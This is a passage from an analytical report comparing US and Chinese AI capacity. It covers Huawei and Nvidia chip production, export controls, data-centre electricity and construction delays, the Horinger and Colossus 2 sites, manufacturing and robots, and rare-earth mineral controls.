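The 1% figure leaves out the 750,000 chips with slower memory that Huawei is already making. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, so these chips equal about 375,000 H100s, more than 40% of Huawei's output this year. Huawei's published plans do not include more such chips, but the company could change its plans if HBM stayed scarce. New model designs that fetch less data from memory would make these chips more useful, although those designs would help Nvidia too.

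More memory alone would probably not be enough for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese companies can supply. This would cost over $40 billion, which Epoch AI regards as implausible, and Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's. In another optimistic case, China's total HBM production grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. Huawei might then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12–18% of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

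The forecast for Nvidia is uncertain because nobody outside the company knows how much memory its 2028 flagship, the Rubin Ultra, will have. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but early reports said a terabyte. If those reports are right, the same supply of memory would be enough for only about a quarter as many chips, and the gap would shrink from 100-fold towards 25-fold, which is still very large.

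Huawei's greatest strength may be its ability to connect chips. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, while Huawei plans to ship systems this year that link 8,192. Huawei cannot give every chip a full-speed connection to every other, so performance depends on software that keeps most traffic between nearby chips. Chinese developers have good reason to help write that software, since they are short of chips and have trouble buying Nvidia's. Better systems would let Huawei get more out of each chip, but there is too little evidence from real use so far to say how much.

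A Chinese EUV machine before 2030 would help Huawei more than any of this, because it would ease the limits on both density and yield. A war over Taiwan would change the comparison even faster by stopping most of Nvidia's production.

### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

According to *China's Semiconductor Strategy and the AI Chip Race* (2025), the October 2022 controls covered chips above certain performance thresholds, equipment that could make them, and the work of US citizens and residents at Chinese chip plants. These restrictions would make it harder for China to buy advanced chips, produce them, or hire people who knew how to make them.

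Most of the goods the United States wanted to restrict are made abroad, so it relies on the *foreign direct product rule*, which claims jurisdiction over foreign goods made with American technology. Nearly every chip factory contains some American equipment, so the rule reaches most of the industry. In December 2024 the government extended the rule and added HBM to the list of restricted goods. Gregory Allen, an analyst quoted by ICLE, a law and economics centre, thought the new version could cover all chipmaking equipment in the world.

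Chinese companies found ways around the rules. According to Epoch AI, Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of processor wafers from TSMC in 2024 through another company, Sophgo. Chinese buyers also stockpiled high-bandwidth memory (HBM) legally, by purchasing it before regulators restricted it.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to much of the world, on terms that varied by country group. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than any the company had legally sold to China since the controls began.

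The US government started reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case in January 2026. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. But Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

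By then the main obstacle was getting approval from Beijing. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each buyer had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. By November, several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval, according to Reuters reporting in The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

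An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong are equivalent to about 600,000 H100s, or two-thirds of the computing power Huawei will produce this year. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told TIME that Beijing has reason to look as if it is blocking American chips, because it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic ones and wants Washington to believe that China can manage without American ones. Pursuing either aim for long would hurt Chinese companies, which are short of computing power.

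On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter but had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why. Beijing's refusal to let the chips in might explain the halt, but Washington was also changing its policy, and two days later the rule on Chinese customers' use of foreign data centres took effect.

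Morrison Foerster describes several other changes in the same rule. Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States. Chip factories have fewer ways to show that an order from an unapproved designer is harmless, which should make a repeat of the Sophgo purchase harder. The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS normally writes its own rules, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written this one.

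### Do the controls slow China down or speed it up?

The controls have held back Chinese production. Allen estimates that they limited SMIC to the "low tens of thousands" of 7-nanometre wafers a month, when it had planned for hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls, because restrictions on HBM and lithography reduce the number of chips, and those on lithography also make each chip weaker. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the resulting American lead in computing power matters more than how closely Chinese models match American ones on tests, since a country needs a lot of compute to use AI throughout its economy.

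Critics reply that the controls give China a reason to make products it used to import. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers now have an incentive to pursue a fully self-reliant chip supply chain. The equipment market shows signs of this. Besi, a Dutch company, leads in machines that bond chips directly to one another. Huawei needs these machines for vertical stacking, and the controls mostly do not cover them. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers accounted for about 27% of Besi's sales in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the last three months of the year.

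Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that the United States should compete for Chinese customers. In April he called conceding the market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, modelled a complete loss of the Chinese market and found that American chipmakers would lose $77 billion of sales in the first year and cut research spending by 24%. That scenario is much harsher than the present controls because it covers every kind of chip. The lost-revenue argument is also weaker for AI chips while demand for them exceeds supply, because Nvidia can sell them to other customers.

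It is hard to establish how much of China's drive for self-reliance the controls caused. The Chinese government set ambitious targets for domestic chips in its *Made in China 2025* plan, seven years before the controls, and SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 at the latest. Beijing also limited imports of the H200, a chip that Washington was willing to let China buy, which is further evidence that the drive does not depend on American restrictions. But four years of controls may have taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers, and the offer may have come too late.

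Both sides could be right about different periods. The controls seem to leave China with much less computing power until at least 2030, while encouraging it to build an industry that the United States could not restrict after that. Whether they are worthwhile depends on when AI becomes powerful enough for the lead to be decisive, and on whether Washington makes use of the time. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) points to the advantages China's industry would have in its protected home market and vast production capacity, and argues that the United States could match that scale only in a coalition with its allies.

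### Who would lose more if the chips stopped

Epoch AI's *China is more exposed to semiconductor supply-chain disruptions than the US*, published by Daniel Carey in October 2026, estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip shortage as America's. Carey used *input-output tables*, which record how much each industry buys from every other. These let an economist trace chips through circuit boards into cars and phones, and so work out how much production depends on them. The study models two disruptions, a shock to supplies from Taiwan and a decoupling of economies that now trade chips with each other. Much of the difference probably comes from China's huge electronics industry, which puts foreign chips into goods for the rest of the world.

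Input-output tables have well-known weaknesses for this purpose. In the simplest models, industries keep using inputs in fixed proportions, although real companies would redesign products or save scarce chips for their most valuable ones. The tables also measure purchases in money, which can hide how much a factory depends on a cheap part, such as a one-dollar chip that a carmaker needs to finish a car.

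Other estimates also find that China would lose more than the United States. Bloomberg Economics, using a separate model, finds that a war between the two countries over Taiwan would reduce China's output by 11% and America's by 6.6% in the first year, and cost the world about $10.6 trillion. The gap between the two countries is smaller than in Carey's study, but the models measure different things, and a war would disrupt much more than chips. The SemiWiki post describes a confidential 2022 report for the American chip industry, which estimated that a cut-off of Taiwanese chips alone would cause an 11% loss for the United States and a larger one for China.

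The United States could well be more exposed than China in AI, an effect that none of these figures measures. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* warns that American leadership in AI depends on Taiwan's supply chain. Huawei gets most of its new processors from SMIC, on the Chinese mainland, which could presumably keep working for a while with the machines it has. At 2026 rates, a disruption that stopped more than 96% of Nvidia's production would leave Nvidia making less new computing power than Huawei. The United States would still have far more chips installed, so China would need years to catch up at its present rate of production.

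## Electricity and the building of data centres

China is short of AI chips but has plenty of electricity to run them. It uses about two and a half times as much electricity as the United States and adds generating capacity roughly ten times as fast, while many American developers wait years for a grid connection. So far, electricity has mattered less than chips in determining which country leads in AI, and China's advantage in power probably won't count for much until at least 2028.

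### From the power station to the chip

Power stations send electricity over long distances at high voltage because less of it is lost on the way. Before a data centre can draw on the grid, the grid operator studies whether the network can carry the extra load and may have to build new lines. At the site, transformers lower the voltage and other equipment converts the grid's alternating current into the direct current that chips use.

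The electricity then goes to racks, cabinets of servers that each take up less than a square metre of floor. According to the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), a rack of Nvidia's 2020 chips drew about 13 kilowatts, a current Blackwell rack draws 130, and a rack of the coming Rubin chips will draw 600. Almost all of this power turns into heat, so the densest racks need liquid cooling, and the pumps, fans and chillers use electricity too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a site's total power at about 1.3 times what its computers use.

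Chips that work together on a training run speed up and pause at the same time. At one site the load jumped from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, far too fast for a gas turbine to follow. Operators install batteries to smooth these swings, and nearly all the factories that make the usual type of battery are in China.

### What one gigawatt runs

Two working data centres show how much computing a gigawatt supports. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes the world's largest AI data centre, which SpaceX runs in Memphis, Tennessee, with Nvidia B200 and B300 chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that uses mostly Ascend 910C chips.

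| | Colossus 2 | Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
| Power for the computers | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| H100-equivalents per gigawatt of computer power | About 1.18 million | About 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents per gigawatt for the whole site | About 900,000 | About 370,000 |

The last two rows come from dividing computing power by electrical power, with the 1.3 multiplier applied in the final row. Nvidia's chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per gigawatt as Huawei's.

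Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, may provide less computing capacity per gigawatt. Epoch AI expects one new building at Horinger that uses the chip to add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or about 270,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. This measure does not account for the 950's faster memory.

### How much electricity each country has

China used 10,400 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 5% more than the year before, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). The increase of about 500 terawatt-hours is close to the 485 that the IEA estimates all the world's data centres used.

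US electricity consumption reached a record 4,195 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to figures from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) reported in TechNews' *EIA：美國 2026、2027 年用電量續創新高，商業用電首超住宅* (2026). In October the EIA expected consumption to grow by 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026).

| | United States | China |
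|---|---|---|
| Electricity used in 2025 | 4,195 TWh | 10,400 TWh |
| Generating capacity added in 2025 | 53 GW | About 540 GW |
| Solar capacity added in 2025 | 27 GW | 315 GW |
| Latest additions | 86 GW planned for 2026 | About 270 GW, January to October 2026 |

The American capacity figures are from EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). They cover only large installations and include batteries, so the comparison with China is approximate. China's total for 2025 is calculated from pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026), which puts the country's capacity at 3.89 terawatts at year-end, up 16.1%.

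China's lead in new capacity overstates its lead in usable power, because solar panels produce nothing at night. Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) reports that capacity reached 4.16 terawatts at the end of October, up 10.9% from a year earlier. But the average plant ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months, about a third of the time and 214 hours less than in the same months of 2025. Output from the larger power producers rose only 1.8%.

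New American capacity has the same weakness. Solar makes up 51% of the 86 gigawatts planned for 2026, and batteries, which store electricity but do not generate it, make up another 28%. Only 6.3 gigawatts is gas. The law firm Foley & Lardner, citing the EIA, expects total fossil fuel and nuclear capacity to shrink by nearly 4.7 gigawatts by May 2027.

The IEA estimates that the United States and China used about 70% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024. Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* cites an IEA projection that American data centres will use 425 terawatt-hours in 2030, 130% more than in 2024. This implies that they used about 185 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 45% of the world total, which leaves roughly a quarter for China. On these figures, data centres used over 4% of American electricity but only about 1% of China's. The IEA also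 expects the two countries to account for 80% of the growth in data-centre electricity use to 2030.

Electricity in general is much less concentrated than AI chips. The United States and China together use about half of the world's electricity, which must total around 28,500 terawatt-hours a year, given that data centres use about 1.7% of it. With current Nvidia chips, 100,000 H100-equivalents, Barnett's upper figure for a frontier training run, need only about 110 megawatts. Almost any industrial country could supply that, so the two governments could not stop a third country from training a frontier model by limiting its electricity.

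### Why American projects wait

The United States has enough electricity for its data centres but struggles to deliver it, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). A company can build a data centre in one to two years, but the IEA estimates waits of two to three years for a transformer, about five years for a gas turbine, and five to ten years for a grid connection in many places.

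In Texas, the queue of large users seeking grid connections, mostly data centres, grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 gigawatts in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never be built, because developers can apply before they have firm plans, but the grid operator still has to study their requests. Some grid operators now ask for larger deposits to discourage speculative applications.

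Permits cause further delays. In a 2025 paper, Anthropic blamed "lengthy, patchwork regulatory processes" for holding up power plants, transmission lines and data centres for years. It expected the American AI industry to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Anthropic would benefit from faster permits, but the IEA also recommends simplifying the permit process.

Residents who worry about electricity prices and the environment have stopped or slowed some projects. The research group Data Center Watch, which the IEA cites, counted 20 projects, worth $98 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025.

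Grid operators also have reason to be careful. Lights flickered from Washington to Chicago when a single data centre disconnected from the grid run by PJM, which serves 13 states and 67 million customers, according to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*. In its auction for 2028–29, PJM secured 6.8 gigawatts less supply than it needs for reliability, according to a December 2026 article in EconoTimes.

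### How companies get round the wait

Some developers generate their own power. Workers began clearing land for xAI's Colossus 2 in February 2025, and its first cluster, of about 278,000 H100-equivalents, was running by October. To power it quickly, the company installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there sooner. The site reached 1.1 million H100-equivalents by June 2026, less than 16 months after work began.

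Power from on-site turbines is expensive. Turbines break down and need maintenance, so a one-gigawatt data centre that relies on them needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of turbines to match the grid's reliability. For less reliable turbine models, the IEA calculates a cost of $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, while large industrial users in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 for grid power. For a data centre running around the clock, the difference is roughly $1,050 to $1,400 a year per kilowatt. But an advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt to build and equip, so a company that expects to profit from opening a year or two early can easily afford the more expensive power.

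Turbine supply is the larger problem. Customers in the United States ordered about 54 gigawatts of turbines in 2025, roughly the leading manufacturers' total annual production capacity. The IEA used satellite images to track 50 gigawatts of planned on-site plants and found that construction had not begun on 75% of that capacity by February 2026. It expects on-site power to meet only 6–13% of the growth in American data-centre capacity to 2030.

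Most projects will therefore need a grid connection. A developer can sometimes connect sooner by agreeing to use less power when the grid is strained, or by building next to an existing power station. Technology companies have signed contracts for 7.1 gigawatts from existing nuclear plants, including some that will restart. They have looser agreements for another 45 gigawatts from small modular reactors, but the first of those will not open until around 2030. Developers can also build in allied countries with spare power.

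### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

Huawei's Horinger data centre is a good test of how much China gains from plentiful power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied the site for Epoch AI using commercial satellite images.

Cottier and Bye began with the cooling equipment, since a building's computers cannot use more power than its cooling can remove as heat. Four buildings had dense rows of cooling towers and chillers, enough to cool about 286 megawatts of computers. Similar buildings in another part of the campus had far fewer, so they assumed that those buildings did not hold powerful AI chips. Water vapour above one tower and blurred colours around moving fans helped show which buildings were running. Three were in operation, and the fourth should open by the end of December.

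Epoch AI then estimated the number of chips. It reduced the power figure to allow for empty racks, because racks in the area are reportedly about 76% full. It then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips would have been available when each building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, and the top of the range is about 13%.

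Weak chips explain only part of the gap. Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt, but it also supplies its computers with 5.6 times as much power. Huawei could presumably get more electricity in Inner Mongolia. A Chinese site that matched Colossus 2 with 910Cs would need about 3 gigawatts, or about 0.25% of China's electricity.

Finding enough chips would be much harder. A site matching Colossus 2's computing power would need about 1.46 million 910Cs, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026, less than two-thirds of that number. More than a tenth of those sold are already at Horinger. Huawei also has customers elsewhere to supply, so it might not have built a larger site even with more chips, but electricity alone could not have closed the gap.

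Horinger has also been slow to build, despite plentiful power. Its buildings have taken about two years each, while the first cluster at Colossus 2 took less than eight months, although xAI started with an existing building. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, a year after Colossus 2 should have 1.8 million.

Horinger is also one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye found only two others that probably match or slightly exceed it. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia's total computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops. That is about 180,000 H100-equivalents if officials counted 8-bit arithmetic and about 370,000 if they counted 16-bit. The higher figure is a third of Colossus 2's capacity.

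### When power would become China's advantage

At the efficiencies of these two sites, the chips that Nvidia will produce in 2026 will need about 20 gigawatts for the computers alone, while Huawei's will need 2 to 3 gigawatts. American companies have far more trouble finding power than Chinese companies do, largely because they buy most of Nvidia's chips and so have many more to run. They have kept building despite this difficulty, and Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

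Chips limit the American build-out as well. The IEA cites analysts who think the supply of high-bandwidth memory can support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year worldwide through 2027. New memory factories take about two years to open, so the shortage could start to ease around 2028. If power lines and turbines are still delayed then, electricity could become the main limit on the growth of American data centres.

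This would help China only if it had many more chips. In the optimistic case from Epoch AI's study of Huawei, the company makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. At the 910C's efficiency, these would need about 33 to 49 gigawatts, including cooling. China's average electricity use grew by about 57 gigawatts in 2025, so one more year of similar growth would be enough to run them. The EIA forecasts that American electricity use for all purposes will grow by only about 10 gigawatts in 2026.

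The American disadvantage would be smaller than this suggests, because chips keep getting more efficient. Computing per watt in leading AI chips has risen by 30–40% a year over the past decade. Even at 30% a year, a gigawatt would run nearly three times as much computing in 2030 as in 2026, although the IEA notes that progress is slowing.

Without large imports, China's advantage will therefore probably come only after 2030. In a discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a contributor to the *AI 2027* forecast similarly gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, when China might have EUV machines and American power shortages could be worse.

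*China's AI Chip Deficit*, by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), estimates that importing three million Nvidia H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. If the chips draw as much power as H100s, they would need about 5 gigawatts, less than a tenth of the growth in China's electricity use in 2025. With them, China could build some of the largest AI data centres in the world, but the US government would have to allow the sales and the Chinese government would have to allow the imports.

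## Factories, minerals and robots

China manufactures about 1.6 times as much as the United States by value, and it installs about nine times as many industrial robots. It also refines nearly all of the rare earths in the strongest magnets, which makers of cars, missiles and robots need. The United States has far more AI chips, but it depends on Chinese parts and minerals for many of the machines that advanced AI might design or control.

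### Why ordinary factories matter for AI

Data centres already use many ordinary industrial goods, such as transformers, batteries, pumps, fans and cable. If AI systems become good at designing physical things, factory capacity will also determine how quickly those designs become robots, weapons or more factories.

If an AI system designs a better drone, engineers still have to get motors and circuit boards, build a prototype, fix whatever breaks in testing and set up a production line. This work goes much faster in a city where suppliers can deliver a changed part within days. Rhodium Group argues that DJI, based in Shenzhen, came to dominate consumer and commercial drones by using the city's dense network of suppliers to revise its designs quickly and cut costs below what foreign competitors could match. A government with the world's best AI model but few factories might have many excellent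 designs and be able to build few of them.

### Shares of world manufacturing

Economists usually measure manufacturing by *value added*, the value of what factories produce minus the cost of the parts and materials they buy. World Bank data cited in *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026) put China's share of the world total at about 28% and the United States' at about 17%. *Quanto vale a indústria de manufatura global?*, a table from the freight software company Cargoson, lists their 2024 value added as $4.7 trillion and $2.9 trillion. China's own figure for its 2025 share is slightly higher, at nearly 30%, according to *China's industrial progress opens doors for the world* (Lyu and Chen, 2026), a commentary for the state news agency.

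ITIF's *New Study Finds US Share of Global Manufacturing Fall to 11 Percent* (2025) cites a much more dramatic 2030 projection from the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO). The last row of the table below uses robot counts from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

| Share of world total | China | United States | Together |
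|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added, 2005 | 9.5% | 21.8% | 31% |
| Manufacturing value added, 2024 | 27.7% | 17.3% | 45% |
| Manufacturing, UNIDO projection for 2030 | 45% | 11% | 56% |
| Industrial robots installed, 2025 | 59% | About 6% | About 65% |

China accounts for all of the growth in the combined share. Between 2005 and 2024, its share rose by 18 percentage points, while the American share fell by more than four.

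I doubt that China will reach 45% by 2030. It gained about one percentage point a year between 2005 and 2024, and would have to gain almost three a year from then on. Xi Jinping warned in 2018 that manufacturing's share of China's own economy was falling too fast (Zhang, 2026, *Steering China's strides toward manufacturing powerhouse*). The goal in the current five-year plan is only to keep that share "reasonable".

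Value added is a crude measure of industrial strength because it counts a dollar of breakfast cereal the same as a dollar of machine tools. Many goods are also cheaper in China, so a comparison in dollars probably understates how much its factories physically produce.

Countries other than the United States and China account for 55% of the world's manufacturing, including 16% in the European Union and 5% in Japan. The United States, the European Union and Japan together manufacture considerably more than China does, so the American position depends heavily on whether its allies' factories would be available to it.

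### Robots

Factories around the world installed about 600,000 industrial robots in 2025. China installed 354,000 of them, and the United States overtook Japan for second place with almost 38,500. About 5 million industrial robots are now in use worldwide. China has around 2 million, roughly 4.5 times as many as Japan, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

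China's lead reflects the size of its industry more than how automated its factories are. The Robot Report, a trade publication, lists China at 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 1,220 in South Korea and 449 in Germany. The United States ranks eighth, also ahead of China. Rhodium Group describes China as close to leading the world in robots per head, but the lower ranking is probably right. If China has 2 million robots, a density of 166 implies about 120 million manufacturing workers, which is plausible. China still relies on a huge human workforce and has more room than its rivals to add robots.

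Chinese companies supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, or 55%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That was down from 57% the year before because foreign companies' installations grew faster. China could lose access to some advanced machines if Japan and Europe stopped selling them, although its own suppliers are improving. Rhodium Group gives the example of Green Harmonic, a Suzhou company that makes precision gears for robot joints. Its gears reportedly match the quality of those from the American company Harmonic Drive and cost 30% less.

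China's position is stronger still in humanoid robots, which companies hope will eventually do a wide range of human jobs. Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese companies make up 63% of the supply chain. It cites a Morgan Stanley calculation that replacing every Chinese part in the second generation of Tesla's Optimus robot would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000. A company trying to sell robots could hardly absorb that increase, but a government might pay it in an emergency. Finding enough parts would be harder, since non-Chinese suppliers would have to expand before they could support mass production.

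Robots also need many *legacy chips*, the older and simpler kind that control motors, manage power and read sensors. A humanoid might contain around 1,000 of them. China made 40% of the world's legacy chips in 2025, up from 32% in 2023, and will probably have about half of world capacity by the end of the decade. American export controls have slowed China's production of legacy chips much less than its production of AI chips.

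### Drones, ships and electrical equipment

Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, reports that Chinese manufacturers are expected to produce 8 to 15 million drones this year. The US Defense Department plans to raise military drone production to 300,000 by 2027. These figures are not directly comparable, because Ferguson seems to have taken the Chinese estimate from a web page of statistics about DJI, and most of those drones are probably civilian. But a factory that makes civilian drones could presumably switch to simple military ones fairly quickly.

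Ukraine expects to make 10 million drones this year, even though it has a tiny share of world manufacturing. A country can make cheap weapons in enormous numbers without American or Chinese levels of industry, which weakens the argument that anyone who captured both states would face little resistance. But Ukraine buys many of its drone parts from China.

The gap is even wider in shipbuilding, where Chinese yards build more than half of the world's merchant tonnage and American yards build well under 1%. China also makes most of the world's batteries. Rhodium Group counts the United States as deficient in transformers and other grid equipment, but notes that Japan and South Korea are preparing to expand production. Expansion by these allies may help American developers who are waiting years for a transformer.

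### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are 17 metals with similar chemistry. Most are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but they occur mixed together, and separating them is slow and polluting.

Miners dig up the ore and concentrate it. A refinery then dissolves the concentrate in acid and passes the solution through long rows of solvent tanks, each separating the metals a little further. This produces powders called oxides. Other plants turn the oxides into metal and mix it with iron and boron. Magnet makers grind the alloy into powder, press it in a magnetic field, bake it and cut it to shape. The main rare earth in these magnets is neodymium, and small amounts of dysprosium or terbium help them stay magnetic at high temperatures.

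China's share of the rare-earth supply chain is smallest in mining. It mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90%, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It processed 99% of heavy rare earths, which include dysprosium and terbium, in 2023, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*. China also makes roughly nine-tenths of rare-earth magnets. A new mine in another country therefore does little for that country's security if the ore still has to go to China for refining.

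Rhodium Group explains this concentration partly by demand. Most magnet makers are in China, so it makes commercial sense to refine rare earths there, and investors see less reason to build refineries elsewhere. The pattern extends beyond rare earths. China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, and its factories account for over half of world demand for copper, lithium, nickel, cobalt and graphite.

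These magnets go into electric cars, wind turbines, missiles, smartphones and the motors of humanoid robots. They are also used in data-centre cooling systems and chipmaking machines. A shortage could slow the production of new AI chips and delay new data centres, but existing chips would keep running.

Germanium could cause a similar delay. China produces about 79% of the world's germanium, which refiners obtain in tiny quantities as a by-product of zinc. Manufacturers use it in the cores of fibre-optic cables, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fibre as an ordinary server rack.

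### The controls of 2025 and the truce

In 2023, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, both used in chips, as an early response to American chip controls. In 2024, it generally banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard industrial materials to the United States.

The larger confrontation came during the 2025 tariff dispute. In April, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. The resulting shortage of magnets led Ford to close a Chicago car plant for a week in May.

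In October 2025 China announced much wider controls, covering five more rare earths and some processing equipment and battery materials. Companies in other countries would also need Chinese permission to export a magnet, or a product containing one, if as little as 0.1% of it was dysprosium or terbium from China. The United States had long claimed similar authority over foreign goods made with American chip technology. Rhodium Group doubts China could enforce such a rule across the whole economy, but thinks the threat of using it against selected companies might be enough.

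China announced the October controls ten days after the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each government suspended its new measure for a year. China also suspended its 2024 ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States.

Both Chinese suspensions were due to end in November 2026. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended the first by two months on November 9, while the two governments negotiated a longer-lasting trade deal. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China extended the second by two months on November 24. Analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*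 (2026) said the timing roughly matched that of the wider trade truce.

| Chinese measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
| Wider rare earth controls, including on foreign-made goods (October 2025) | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States (2024) | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
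| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users (2024) | In force |

China therefore has considerable leverage even during the truce. It can delay or refuse licences for dysprosium and terbium without announcing a new policy, and the military ban still applies to American weapons makers.

### Minerals compared with chips

Mineral controls can do damage faster than chip controls. A carmaker that runs out of one type of magnet has to stop its assembly line, even if it has every other part. A Chinese company that can no longer buy Nvidia chips can keep using the ones it has, and it falls behind only as its competitors install newer ones. Stockpiles, such as Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory, can delay the effect further.

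Both kinds of control take years to get around. Rare earth mining projects outside China take about eight years on average, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited by Rhodium Group, so one that started when China introduced its April 2025 licences would open around 2033. Some projects were already under way, but Rhodium Group expects China to keep substantial leverage until at least 2030 even if those go well. China is also unlikely to have its own EUV machines before 2030.

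After that, the United States may have the easier task. Refining rare earths is difficult and polluting, but the chemistry is well known, and the main obstacle is that Chinese companies can sell more cheaply. Governments can address this by guaranteeing a minimum price or agreeing to buy the output in advance. For germanium, Rhodium Group suggests that the large data-centre companies could provide enough demand to support a small production network in the United States, Canada and Belgium. China, by contrast, has to reproduce ASML's EUV machines, which no other company has managed to do, and keep up as ASML improves them.

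Stockpiling also favours the country that needs minerals over the country that needs AI chips. Magnet makers use very little dysprosium, and a store of it will be just as useful in ten years, but stored AI chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear.

The exchange of 2025 showed that each government could hurt the other enough to make it back down on a new restriction. But both kept their older controls, the United States on advanced chips and China through its April licences. The truce has survived at least one new American restriction. Washington announced its rule on Chinese customers' use of foreign data centres on November 19, 2026, and China extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban five days later.

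The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing restricted chipmaking machines in China. Without servicing, those machines would gradually wear out. Chinese chipmakers depend heavily on them, since foreign companies still have about three-quarters of China's market for chipmaking equipment. Rhodium Group expects that China could respond by restricting exports of magnets, tungsten or molybdenum, all of which the makers of those machines need. Restrictions on both sides could reduce chip production in China, the United States and allied countries.

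### Is industrial depth worth more than better models?

Rhodium Group criticises Washington for focusing on chips, cloud computing and models, where the United States is strong. It expects more of AI's value to come from robots, vehicles and other connected devices in the 2030s. China could build these devices cheaply, deploy them in its own factories and use the resulting data to improve its models, which would help it build better devices. In Rhodium Group's pessimistic scenario for 2035, this cycle leaves the United States with excellent models but far less influence over how the world uses AI.

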